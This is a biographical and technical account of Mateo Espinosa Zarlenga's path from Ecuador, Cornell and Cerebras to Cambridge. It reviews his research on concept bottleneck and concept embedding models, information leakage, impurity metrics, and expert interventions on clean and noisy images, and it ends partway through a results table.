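# Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga: career and research on concept-based interpretability

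## Education, work at Cerebras and the choice of research problem, to 2021

Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga is a computer scientist and a Junior Research Fellow at Trinity College, Oxford. He designs neural networks that explain their predictions through concepts people understand. In this field, a concept is a property that people can name and a model can predict, such as "has black wings" for a photograph of a bird. He came to the subject by way of physics, student projects on ants and drones, and three and a half years at Cerebras, a company that makes computer chips.

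### Ecuador and Cornell

Espinosa Zarlenga grew up in Ecuador and did well in science and mathematics at school. He made the national mathematics Olympiad team and took part in several international competitions. He was one of Ecuador's six contestants at the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to the official results in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*.

He wanted to continue with mathematics in a more applied form, and first looked at physics degrees. He applied to 16 universities, according to *Mateo Espinosa's PhD explores how to improve the application of machine learning*, a profile by Gates Cambridge, the trust that later funded his doctorate. That same year the Ecuadorian government announced scholarships for students with places at the world's top 50 universities, and Cornell accepted him. He studied both physics and computer science for a couple of years,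 then dropped physics so he could graduate sooner and begin a master's degree. Computer science appealed to him because it had "the fun of theorems" and he could still apply it.

His first research was in biophysics, where he spent a summer modelling how single-celled organisms synchronise their cell cycles by exchanging chemical signals. During his master's in engineering he worked in two laboratories. The first was a robotics lab, where he used machine learning to track ants that raid other colonies and steal their eggs, to work out how the ants organise an attack. The second studied swarms of small drones for joint tasks such as search and rescue.

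The drone work led to his first publications, under the shorter name Mateo Espinosa. The best documented is *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices*, by Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2019). Microservices are the many small programs that large internet companies now link together in place of one big one. The Cornell team built six complete applications this way, including a social network, a banking system and a controller for a drone swarm, and measured how they strained the hardware. They wrote two versions of the drone controller. In one, the drones did most of their own image recognition and obstacle avoidance, which avoided network delays but was limited by their small onboard computers. In the other, the cloud did nearly all the work and the drones mainly collected sensor data. The paper has 24 authors, so it is weak evidence of what any one student contributed.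 The entry *Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, credits him with a few more papers on drones and microservices between 2018 and 2020. None of them is about explaining a model's decisions.

### Cerebras

He finished at Cornell in 2017 and was preparing to apply for doctorates, with jobs as a fallback. While in San Francisco for an interview, he visited Cerebras Systems, a start-up with around ten employees that an acquaintance had co-founded. The company offered him a job soon afterwards. By the time he left, three and a half years later, it had 250 employees in four offices.

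Cerebras sells the Wafer-Scale Engine, a very large processor for neural networks made from a nearly whole silicon wafer, which chip makers normally cut into many separate chips. Espinosa Zarlenga helped design the software that let researchers train and run their own models on the processor. Towards the end of his time there, outside customers were using the system for cancer research and drug discovery.

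Reports of how much the Cerebras system sped up customers' work vary. The Gates Cambridge profile mentions a 300-fold acceleration of cancer prediction and gives no source. The number matches a statement on Cerebras' customer page *Argonne National Laboratory* by Rick Stevens, an associate director of Argonne, a US government laboratory. He credits the company with cutting "experiment turnaround time" on cancer prediction models by a factor of 300. Argonne and Cerebras had announced their partnership in November 2019, and that month Fortune (2019) put the system at 100 times the speed of Argonne's fastest computer. Cerebras' *Customer Case Study* says the drug company GSK reported an 80-fold cut in training time. It also says that training one model took about 2.5 days, against an estimated 24 days on a 16-node cluster of graphics processors, which is closer to a tenfold cut, presumably because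 the baselines differ. Most of these figures come from customers on Cerebras' own pages, and all of them describe the whole machine, so they don't measure any one engineer's contribution.

Espinosa Zarlenga has said that the job taught him how to turn an idea into a practical application. He then went back to university for an MPhil in Advanced Computer Science at Cambridge, which he completed in 2021. Cambridge attracted him partly for its history in computing and partly for its research on explaining machine learning.

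### Why interpretability

*Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning* (Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) begins by informally defining interpretability as the ability to describe the inside of a system in a way people can understand. Espinosa Zarlenga's reason for working on it was practical. In a statement for Gates Cambridge (*Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga*), he wrote that his work at the start-up and then his MPhil had made it "abundantly clear" to him that a lack of interpretability often hinders the use of machine learning. He thought the problem was worst in healthcare, where transparency and accountability matter most.

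In the longer profile, he said that computers had become very good with images, but that medicine relies heavily on tables of measurements and patient details. He was surprised that medicine had made so little use of machine-learning models, and thought a big reason was that "we do not understand how they are making decisions".

This is only a practitioner's impression, since he named no hospital that had turned a model down and no project that had failed for lack of an explanation, but it explains the kind of research he chose. He wanted systems that performed well and could also "explain their decisions using concepts that are intuitive to users", so that a doctor, for example, would get reasons in medical terms. He hoped that such systems might allow earlier treatment of critical patients, and perhaps suggest new leads for research outside medicine.

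### The concept bottleneck model

A design that fitted this aim had appeared in July 2020, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) at Stanford and Google. It built on an idea that other researchers had used in 2009 to identify faces and animals, which was to predict named attributes first. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate, and the older approach survived mainly in special applications. *Concept Bottleneck Models* showed that a modern network could also predict attributes first, with a modest loss of accuracy.

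A concept bottleneck model (CBM) classifies an image in two steps. Given a photograph of a raven, for example, the concept encoder *g* first turns the pixels *x* into a short list of scores for concepts such as "black wings", "black beak" and "large". The label predictor *f* then predicts the species from those scores alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)) and the list is the bottleneck. If the model predicts "crow" because it wrongly scored the bird as not large, a birdwatcher can correct that score and rerun the label predictor, which then predicts "raven". The two species come from an example in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022). Espinosa Zarlenga later wrote on his University of Cambridge staff page that the design is attractive because the model must produce its list of concepts before it predicts a label, so every prediction comes with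 an explanation.

To build a CBM, an engineer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and adds a penalty during training whenever a neuron disagrees with the human label for its concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In *independent* training, the label predictor learns from the true concept labels and meets the encoder's imperfect scores only when the model is in use.
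- In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
- In *joint* training, both parts learn together. They minimise the error on the species plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ is a number that the engineer chooses. A small λ lets the model bend its concepts to get the species right.

Their bird test used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the test photographs, the joint CBM 19.9%, and the other two CBMs about 24%. All three CBMs got individual concepts wrong about 3% of the time. When the team tried to recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training, the error was about 9%, which supports building the concepts in from the start. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts,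 the CBMs were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

The bird figures call for some caution because the concept labels describe the species more than the individual bird. The CUB attribute labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A photographed bird that looks unlike its species will therefore have the wrong labels.

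The birdwatcher's change to the list is a *concept intervention*. A person corrects the model or gives it a hint by setting a concept to its true value while the model is in use, without retraining it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives an example in which the hint comes first: a radiologist tells the model that an x-ray shows bone spurs before the model has processed the image.

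Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying true values from the dataset. For birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all those describing wing colour, and left alone any body part that the photograph did not show. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after the simulated expert had corrected several groups of attributes, taken in random order. On the x-rays, two corrections reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and the simulated one made none.

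*Intervenability* is how much a model's answers improve as people set more of its concepts correctly. If the birdwatcher then confirms the beak and the wings, a model with good intervenability should become more confident in "raven". But when Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with a very small λ and replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly. In the x-ray tests, independent training gave the best answers once the simulated expert had corrected all ten concepts, but slightly worse answers than the other methods when there was no expert. Espinosa Zarlenga also sees intervenability as a kind of honesty check, because it separates a model that uses its concepts to reach an answer from one that reports concepts but reaches its answer another way.

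Without size on the list of labelled concepts, the raven and the crow have identical lists, because both are black all over, and no correction by the birdwatcher can tell them apart. This problem is called *concept incompleteness*, which means that the labelled concepts do not contain all the information the task needs. In information theory notation, a set of concepts *C* is complete when I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts are known, the image *X* adds almost nothing about the species *Y*. Few real datasets come close to this, because labels cost money and it is hard to list in advance everything a future task will depend on.

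A network can get around the gap because its score for "black beak" is a number between 0 and 1, and nothing in joint training prevents that score from settling at 0.99 for ravens and 0.91 for crows. A person reading the list would take both scores to mean "yes", but the label predictor can use the difference to pick the species. This is *information leakage*, where a concept's representation contains information that does not belong to that concept. Formally, leakage about the task occurs when the model's score for concept *i* contains more information about the species than the concept's true label does, or I(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*). A score can leak information about another concept in the same way.

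Leakage helps accuracy, and it may account for part of the joint model's lead on the birds. The usual worry is that it can make interventions backfire. If the birdwatcher confirms that the crow's beak is black by setting the score to 1, the hidden signal about size is lost, and the model could switch from a right answer to a wrong one even though the hint was correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga finished his MPhil at Cambridge in 2021. In May of that year, a paper from the university, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, provided evidence that concept scores carry more information than their names suggest. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image drove each concept score. They found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, even where the scores were accurate. A high score for "black beak", for example, might depend little on the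 beak. They concluded that it was questionable whether CBMs were useful in their existing form.

Koh and colleagues had also seen the difficulty with incomplete concepts. As one remedy, they considered a side channel, a direct path from the image to the answer that carries whatever the concepts miss. But the side channel may contain its own version of "large", so that when the birdwatcher corrects the size on the list, the old value still reaches the label predictor. Koh and colleagues left this problem to future work, and Espinosa Zarlenga took up a similar one in the first years of his doctorate, with concept embedding models.

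## First doctoral years at Cambridge, 2021 to early 2023: concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga began his doctorate in computer science at Cambridge in 2021, as a member of St Edmund's College and a Gates Cambridge scholar. He joined the research group of Mateja Jamnik, who began lecturing at the university in 2003 and has been Professor of Artificial Intelligence there since October 2019 (Jamnik, 2024). She combines machine learning with models of how people reason informally to make AI systems easier to explain, and applies this research to personalised medicine and tutoring. Her work suited Espinosa Zarlenga, who wanted doctors to receive explanations in medical terms.

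### Extracting rules from a trained network

The earliest paper on his Cambridge publication list is *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021), written for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It takes a different approach to explanation from the concept bottleneck, starting with an already trained network and looking for a set of IF-THEN rules that would give the same answers. For example, a rule might assign a tumour to a particular type if the activity of one gene is above a certain level and that of another is below a certain level.

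Zohreh Shams, then at Cambridge, had already worked on an earlier method of this kind, REM-D. It finds rules that link the network's last hidden layer to its answer, rewrites each condition in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Each condition can turn into several new ones, which the method has to combine in every possible way, so the number of rules can grow very quickly.

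The new method, ECLAIRE, treats each layer separately. It first learns rules that link a layer's activity to the network's answer. It then learns, directly from the inputs, when each rule applies. The final rule set pools the results from all the layers and predicts by majority vote. This avoids the explosion because the running time grows at most in proportion to *dN*³*m*, for a network with *d* hidden layers of at most *m* neurons and *N* training examples.

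On one breast cancer task, predicting a tumour's subtype from gene activity, ECLAIRE produced about 48 rules on average and reached 94.1% accuracy. REM-D produced about 1,570 rules and reached 91.9%, while the network itself reached 97.9%. ECLAIRE fell much further behind the network when recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet, scoring 55.7% against the network's 95%. On a large particle physics dataset, it produced nearly 1,500 rules, too many for most people to read.

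Even a short rule set would only approximate the network, and a doctor would have to read it in terms of raw measurements. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids both problems because its concepts are a step in the calculation and people choose them. Its weakness is that the list of concepts is often incomplete.

### Two vectors for each concept

The concept embedding model (CEM) was the main result of these years. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2022, in a paper with twelve authors. Pietro Barbiero, also at Cambridge, was equal first author. He later worked in a group at USI, a university in Lugano (*Pietro Barbiero*, USI), and has since moved to IBM Research. He and Espinosa Zarlenga gave a tutorial together in 2026.

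By then, Shams was dividing her time between Cambridge and Babylon Health, a digital health company. She later led research at Leap Laboratories, a start-up, and is now a senior research manager at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, according to MATS's *Zohreh Shams*. She is also an affiliated lecturer at Cambridge.

Two other co-authors came from outside Cambridge. Giuseppe Marra was a research fellow at KU Leuven in Belgium, where he is now an assistant professor, according to Underline's *Giuseppe Marra*. He works on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning. Francesco Giannini was at the University of Siena. Both wrote another paper with Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and Jamnik in 2023, *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, which is on USI's publication list.

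An ordinary CBM gives its label predictor one number per concept. A CEM gives it a vector, which is a short row of numbers (16 of them in the tests on photographs). For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image: an active one, *c*⁺, for when the concept is present, and an inactive one, *c*⁻, for when it is absent. A small scoring function reads both and estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present. The model then mixes the two vectors in that proportion:

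*c* = *p* · *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *c*⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts, joined end to end. For the 112 concepts of CUB, the bird dataset, its input is 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in an ordinary CBM. A person using the model still sees 112 probabilities. Training works as in a joint CBM.

An expert intervenes by changing *p*. In the paper's example, the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1, so the label predictor receives 0.1*c*⁺ + 0.9*c*⁻. The expert knows that the concept is present and sets *p* to 1, so the label predictor receives *c*⁺ alone. If *c*⁺ were (2, 0) and *c*⁻ were (0, 1), this correction would change the mixed vector from (0.2, 0.9) to (2, 0).

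This helps with the raven and the crow when nobody has labelled size. A birdwatcher who confirms "black beak" in an ordinary CBM wipes out any hidden signal about size, but in a CEM the same correction changes only the mixing. Both vectors still come from the photograph, so a raven's active vector for "black beak" can differ from a crow's, and the difference survives the correction. (On unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, this turned out to be a weakness, which he took up later in his doctorate.)

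The design does not guarantee that *c*⁺ will work well by itself, because during training the label predictor would normally receive only mixtures. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added a step called RandInt, short for random interventions. Each time the model processes a training example, RandInt replaces its estimate *p* for each concept with the true value with a probability of 0.25. If RandInt selects "black wings" and the bird does have them, the label predictor receives only the active vector for that concept, so any error on the species adjusts that vector and not the inactive one. Higher probabilities made the model respond better to corrections but slightly reduced its accuracy without expert help, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25.

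RandInt did much less for ordinary CBMs. It helped them slightly on the bird dataset and seemed to hurt them when the concepts were incomplete. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary CBM has no spare capacity in its concepts for training to adjust, so the label predictor may learn to rely less on each concept.

### Accuracy without corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with four other models. A Boolean CBM passes on only a yes or a no for each concept, and a fuzzy CBM passes on a number between 0 and 1. A hybrid CBM adds extra neurons that have no concept labels, much like the side channel that Koh and colleagues had considered in 2020, and here it had as many numbers in its bottleneck as the CEM. The fourth was an ordinary network with no concept labels at all. They trained each model from five random starting points on five tasks, three of them synthetic:

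- In *XOR*, the concepts say whether each of two numbers is above 0.5, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is.
- In *Trigonometry*, the concepts give the signs of three hidden numbers, and the answer depends on whether two of those numbers add up to more than zero.
- In *Dot*, the concepts say whether each of two arrows points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the answer is whether the two arrows point roughly the same way as each other.
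- In *CUB*, the bird task, the concepts are enough to identify the species.
- *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities. The team took eight yes-or-no attributes of each face and made every combination a class, which gives 256 classes, but supplied labels for only six of the attributes. A model that got all six right would still have to choose between four classes.

The average percentages of correct answers were as follows.

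| Task | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trigonometry | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Dot | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CUB | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

The largest gap is on Dot, where the Boolean and fuzzy CBMs did no better than guessing. The CEM's lead there is up to 45 points in the paper's main text and about 49 in the detailed results in the appendix. Its lead over the concept-free network on CelebA is 5 points in the main text and just under 4 in the appendix.

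The Boolean and fuzzy CBMs failed on XOR because all the models used a label predictor with a single linear layer, which can't compute XOR from two numbers. The two concepts contain everything needed for the answer, so a more complex label predictor would have fixed this without representing concepts as vectors.

The CUB scores are also low for the time. Koh and colleagues had reported about 80% for their joint CBM in 2020. The CEM's 77% was lower, presumably because the underlying networks differed. The paper's comparison between models still holds, and the models ranked the same when the team repeated the photograph tests with a smaller network.

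The hybrid CBM came close to the CEM in accuracy on every dataset except CUB, and even there its results varied so much between runs that the two models' ranges overlap. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from giving the bottleneck more capacity. The CEM's own contribution has to be in how well its vectors match their concepts and how it responds to corrections.

To measure how well a model's vectors matched the concepts, the team devised a concept alignment score. It groups photographs whose vectors for a concept are similar and checks whether each group shares the same true label for it. The CEM scored 96% on Dot against the hybrid's 73%, and led by smaller margins on CUB and CelebA. But on CUB the concept-free network scored 82%, slightly above the Boolean and fuzzy CBMs, which had been trained on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspected this was because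 some attributes occur only in certain species, so a network that sorts birds by species also sorts them by attribute. If so, a high score on CUB is weak evidence that a model has learned the concepts themselves.

In another test, they trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM on CUB with only 28 of the 112 concepts. Both identified species with about 77% accuracy. They then used simple linear models to predict the other 84 concepts from each bottleneck. The linear models got 94.33% of the labels right using the CEM's vectors and 91.83% using the hybrid's, so the CEM cut the errors by almost a third.

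In a plot of the vectors for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two separate clusters, and within each cluster birds of the same species lay close together. The paper presents this as a sign that CEMs capture meaning beyond their labels. But if a vector for white wings also indicates the species, that is information leakage.

### Right and wrong corrections

The team simulated an expert who corrected concepts in random order, as Koh and colleagues had done. The corrections had little effect on the hybrid CBM, because its label predictor could rely on the extra neurons, which no expert can correct. They had a large effect on the CEM, and after them it performed far better than the ordinary CBMs on CelebA.

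According to the paper's abstract, corrections help CEMs more than they help standard CBMs. But in the appendix's results for CUB, the bird dataset, fuzzy CBMs tended to gain more from corrections than the CEM did, except when the encoder and label predictor were trained in sequence. So the advantage from corrections is clearest where concept labels are missing, which is also the more common situation outside benchmarks.

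The team also set concepts to the wrong values to test how an expert's mistakes would affect the models. The accuracy of ordinary CBMs fell quickly. The CEM lost little accuracy after a few errors, but got steadily worse with more. The hybrid CBM hardly changed, for the same reason that correct values had little effect on it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that even the wrong vector in a CEM still carries useful information about the answer. If a birdwatcher wrongly says that a crow's beak is not black, the inactive vector may still contain enough information about the photograph to point to a crow. This would mean that the CEM tolerates mistakes because of leaked information, but the team left the explanation for future work to test.

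### Measuring impurity

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, presented at the AAAI conference in February 2023, the same researchers treated such extra information as a fault, which they called impurity, and proposed two ways to measure it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and Shams were equal first authors, and Jamnik was the senior author. Later work, such as *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), cites the paper when discussing concept leakage.

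Impurity is hard to measure because concepts are often related. Birds with black wings often have black beaks, so a score for "black wings" should help predict beak colour. Existing measures came from the neighbouring field of disentanglement, which usually assumes that the factors behind an image are independent, so these measures would count this connection as a defect. The new measures assess whether a learned concept reveals more or less about the other concepts than its true label would.

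The *oracle impurity score* checks the concepts one at a time. For each pair of concepts *i* and *j*, a small network tries to predict the true label of *j* from the model's representation of *i*. The quality of the prediction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, goes into a table π(*Ĉ*, *C*). A second table, π(*C*, *C*), holds the results of doing the same with the true labels in place of the model's representations. For *k* concepts, the score is

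OIS = 2 ‖π(*Ĉ*, *C*) − π(*C*, *C*)‖ / *k*

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Take a model with only two concepts, wings and beak. If the true label for black wings predicts a black beak with a quality of 0.7, the model's score for black wings does so with 0.9, and the tables otherwise agree, then the oracle impurity score is 2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.2. A score of 0 means that the representations are as informative as the true labels and no more. The maximum is 1.

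Information about a concept can also be spread thinly across the representations of many other concepts. The *niche impurity score* measures this by excluding every representation that correlates with a given concept and testing how well the rest can predict it. The score averages the results over all concepts and many correlation thresholds.

To test the measures, the team built two artificial sets of scores for five concepts. In the clean set, a score between 0.95 and 1 meant "yes", a score between 0 and 0.05 meant "no", and the exact value was random. In the impure set, the exact value within each range encoded the state of the other four concepts, so one score was enough to work out all five. The two sets were identical when rounded to yes or no. The oracle impurity score was about 5% for the clean set and 23% for the impure one, and the niche impurity score was 66% and 72%. Of four standard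 disentanglement measures, three showed no significant difference between the sets and the fourth differed by half a percentage point.

The paper gives two practical reasons for treating impurity as a fault. One is that it can hide a model's reliance on accidental patterns. The team trained a CBM on simple images of squares, ellipses and hearts, and gave 75% of the images a background colour that matched their class. On images without the coloured backgrounds, the model still predicted the concepts well but struggled to predict the class, even though the concepts fully determine the class in this dataset. Checking only the accuracy of the concepts would have missed this problem. However, the model's impurity scores were higher than those of a CBM trained on the original images. Its concept scores had probably been encoding the background colour as well.

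The other reason is that impurity can make corrections backfire, because changing one concept's score can alter what the label predictor receives about another. The team compared two CBMs with similar accuracy on the shape images. One limited its concept scores to between 0 and 1, and the other left them unrestricted, which gives more room for hidden information. Correcting randomly chosen concepts to their true values improved the first model but significantly harmed the second, which had considerably higher impurity scores. Because the two models needed slightly different methods of correction, the team also compared two unrestricted models that differed only in the size of the label predictor. The one with higher impurity scores again got worse when corrected. This is good evidence that the measures can indicate when corrections are unsafe, though it rests on a few small models and a synthetic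 dataset.

Training on concept labels did not guarantee purity either. Concept whitening, another method that learns from human concept labels, was at least as impure on the oracle score as methods trained without them.

None of these comparisons included a CEM, although the oracle impurity score works for vectors as well as single numbers. A CEM would probably have scored badly, because its vectors for white wings also grouped birds by species. Yet on CelebA, corrections worked well in CEMs and helped ordinary CBMs little. This may be because a correction overwrites the extra information in an ordinary CBM, but only switches between vectors in a CEM. High impurity is therefore a poor guide to whether corrections will fail in a CEM. By 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga was defending leakage in print.

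## Later doctoral work, 2023 to mid-2025: expert corrections, unfamiliar inputs, teaching and service

The concept embedding model (CEM) responded well to corrections partly because of RandInt, the training step that sets randomly chosen concepts to their true values. Over the next two and a half years, much of Espinosa Zarlenga's research was about how models respond to human corrections. He first trained models to make better use of corrections, and later found that corrections can fail badly when the input is unfamiliar.

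### Training a model to expect corrections

In *Learning to Receive Help* (NeurIPS 2023), Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in RandInt. RandInt penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or ten, so training does not push the model to improve as it gets more help. It also treats all concepts as equally likely to need correcting, although an expert with limited time should correct the most important ones first.

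Their new model, IntCEM (short for intervention-aware CEM), keeps the CEM's two vectors per concept. It adds a *policy*, a component that suggests which concept a person should check next. Each training step rehearses a series of corrections:

1. The training procedure sets each concept to its true value with a probability of 0.25, as in RandInt.
2. It then makes between one and six further corrections, one at a time. The policy chooses each concept, based on the current vectors and the corrections so far.
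3. The model predicts the answer before and after these further corrections, and a mistake afterwards counts for more. The extra weight is 1.1 to the power of the number of corrections, so after six of them a mistake counts about 1.77 times as much as one at the start.

The policy learns by imitating an oracle called Skyline, which has access to the true labels. Skyline picks the concept whose correction would most increase the probability of the right answer. Suppose the bird is a raven and the model gives "raven" a probability of 0.4. If confirming the black wings would raise this to 0.5 and confirming the large size would raise it to 0.8, Skyline picks size. Skyline can't be used on a new photograph because it needs the answer in advance, so the policy learns to predict Skyline's choice from the information available to the model.

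The full training objective adds up three errors:

*L* = λ_roll · *L*_roll + *L*_pred + λ_concept · *L*_concept

The first term measures how far the policy departs from Skyline, the second measures mistakes in the answer, and the third measures mistakes in the concepts. An engineer who expects only a few corrections per photograph would choose a large λ_roll, which favours quick gains.

The team tested IntCEM on the bird and celebrity photographs and on a synthetic task where the model is given 12 images of handwritten digits and decides whether the digits add up to at least half the maximum. They also made incomplete versions of the bird and digit tasks by withholding some concept labels. Without corrections, the best IntCEM reached 78.0% on the birds and 38.1% on the celebrities, compared with 79.0% and 31.0% for the CEM. The largest λ_roll gave the best result on the celebrities, but on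 the birds it made both the species and the concept predictions less accurate than the CEM's.

With corrections in random order, IntCEM did significantly better than the other models on all five tasks. On the bird and celebrity photographs, correcting about a quarter of the concepts improved accuracy by around 10%. After many random corrections, IntCEM did better than a CEM whose corrections Skyline had chosen. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues called this better than the CEM's theoretical best, which is too strong because Skyline picks one concept at a time without accounting for later picks, so another order could in principle do better.

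The learned policy matched or outperformed CooP, an earlier method that estimates how much each possible correction would change the answer, and ran up to about twice as fast. The policy also seems to improve the model itself, since a model trained with random choices in place of the policy gained significantly less from corrections.

IntCEM is slow to train because every training step simulates a series of corrections. It also responds more strongly to wrong corrections, which matters because the experts in these tests were again simulated and never made mistakes. The team suggested large studies with real users as future work.

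They also detected more information leakage in IntCEM than in CEMs or ordinary concept bottleneck models (CBMs). Espinosa Zarlenga and his co-authors had treated such extra information as a fault in February 2023, but now suggested that it might be "a healthy byproduct" of richer concept representations, though they wanted more work on its consequences. Other researchers still treated leakage as a problem. Banerji and colleagues (2025), at the Alan Turing Institute and King's College London, proposed separate scores for leakage about the task and leakage between concepts, and found that both strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects it.

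### Concepts in tables of data

Espinosa Zarlenga had been drawn to the subject by its medical uses, and he had noted that medicine relies heavily on tables of measurements, where it is less obvious what a concept would be. In *TabCBM*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023) offered what they described as the first definition of a concept for such data. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) summarises this definition as a nonlinear function of a group of related columns. In a patient's record, for example, several blood measurements that rise together might form one concept. TabCBM can learn from concept labels where they exist and look for concepts itself where they don't, and an expert can correct its concepts as in other CBMs. The team reported that it found important concepts in synthetic datasets modelled on tasks such as measuring gene activity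 in single cells. These datasets are closer to his medical aim than photographs of birds and celebrities, but the experiments didn't test the method with doctors or patients. Someone must also work out what a discovered concept means before it can serve as an explanation in medical terms.

### Why corrections fail on noisy images

Corrections should be most useful when the input is difficult. For example, an x-ray may be noisy enough to confuse a model, while a radiologist can still see the bone spurs and could set that concept by hand. Such an x-ray is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) reported what they believed to be the first study of corrections on such inputs.

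They tested corrections on photographs with "salt and pepper" noise, which scatters black and white specks over the image. On the celebrity task, correcting all six concepts raised the CEM's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.8% on clean photographs, but only from 6.5% to 11.8% on noisy ones. An ordinary CBM reached 40.2% on both after the same corrections.

The cause is the same feature that helps a CEM when concepts are incomplete. Once a person has corrected every concept in an ordinary CBM, nothing from the noisy photograph reaches the label predictor. In a CEM, a correction selects between two vectors that both come from the photograph. Noise can make both vectors unlike those used to train the label predictor, so even the correct one can be a misleading input. The team called this *leakage poisoning*. In two-dimensional plots of the CEM's vectors for bird photographs, the clean and noisy images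 formed separate clusters, even after the team had corrected all the concepts.

When a model's concepts are incomplete, it needs other information from the image to influence its answer, even after an expert corrects the concepts. This conflicts with making corrections work on unfamiliar images, where that information is distorted and still affects the answer. The CEM's advantage with the raven and the crow therefore depends on the photograph being similar to the training images.

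### MixCEM

The proposed solution, MixCEM (short for mixture of concept embeddings model), splits each concept vector into two parts. One part is fixed after training and is the same for every photograph, so it can't carry information about a particular image. The other part comes from the photograph, and the model reduces it when it is unsure about the concept. For the active vector, the formula is

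*c*⁺ = *c̄*⁺ + (1 − *H*(*p*)) · *r*⁺(*x*)

where *c̄*⁺ is the fixed part, *r*⁺(*x*) is the part computed from the image *x*, and *p* is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The inactive vector has the same form. *H* is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the model gives "black beak" a probability of 0.5, the prediction is as uncertain as possible. The entropy is 1, so the scaling factor is 0 and only the fixed vector remains. At a probability of 0.9, the entropy is about 0.47, and the model keeps about 53% of the part that comes from the image. The design relies on the team's observation that noise makes concept predictions much less certain.

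The model then mixes the active and inactive vectors as a CEM does. When a birdwatcher confirms the black beak, the correction changes the mixing but not the scaling, which still reflects the model's original uncertainty. On a noisy photograph, the correction therefore selects a vector close to the fixed active one, much as it would set the concept to 1 in an ordinary CBM. On a clean photograph, the selected vector can still include the hidden signal about size.

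Training adds a penalty for wrong answers predicted from the fixed vectors and the true concept labels alone, which forces the fixed vectors to be useful without the image. It also removes image-specific parts at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without them, and it keeps RandInt.

The scaling would let most of the damaged information through if the model were confidently wrong about a noisy concept. To reduce this risk, the team adjusted the model's probabilities after training to match its real error rates more closely. This helped with noisy images on the harder bird and animal tasks, but made results worse on the celebrity task.

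### Results on clean and noisy images

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over three training runs. It includes a probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), an earlier model that also uses fixed vectors for its concepts. For the birds, "some corrected" means the simulated expert had corrected 20% of the groups of related concepts, in random order. For the celebrities, "all corrected" means the expert had corrected all six concepts.

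| Task and condition | Ordinary CBM | ProbCBM | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, clean, none corrected | 71.0 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| Birds, clean, some corrected | 80.4 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| Birds, noisy, none corrected | 14.4 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Birds, noisy, some corrected | 38.3 | 21.7 | 32.6 | 57.1 | 62.2 |
| Celebrities, clean, none corrected | 24.2 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
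| Celebrities, clean, all corrected | 40.2 | 63.0 | 54.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 |
| Celebrities, noisy, none corrected | 10.7 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| Celebrities, noisy, all corrected | 40.2 | 63.0 | 11.8 | 33.2 | 62.5 |

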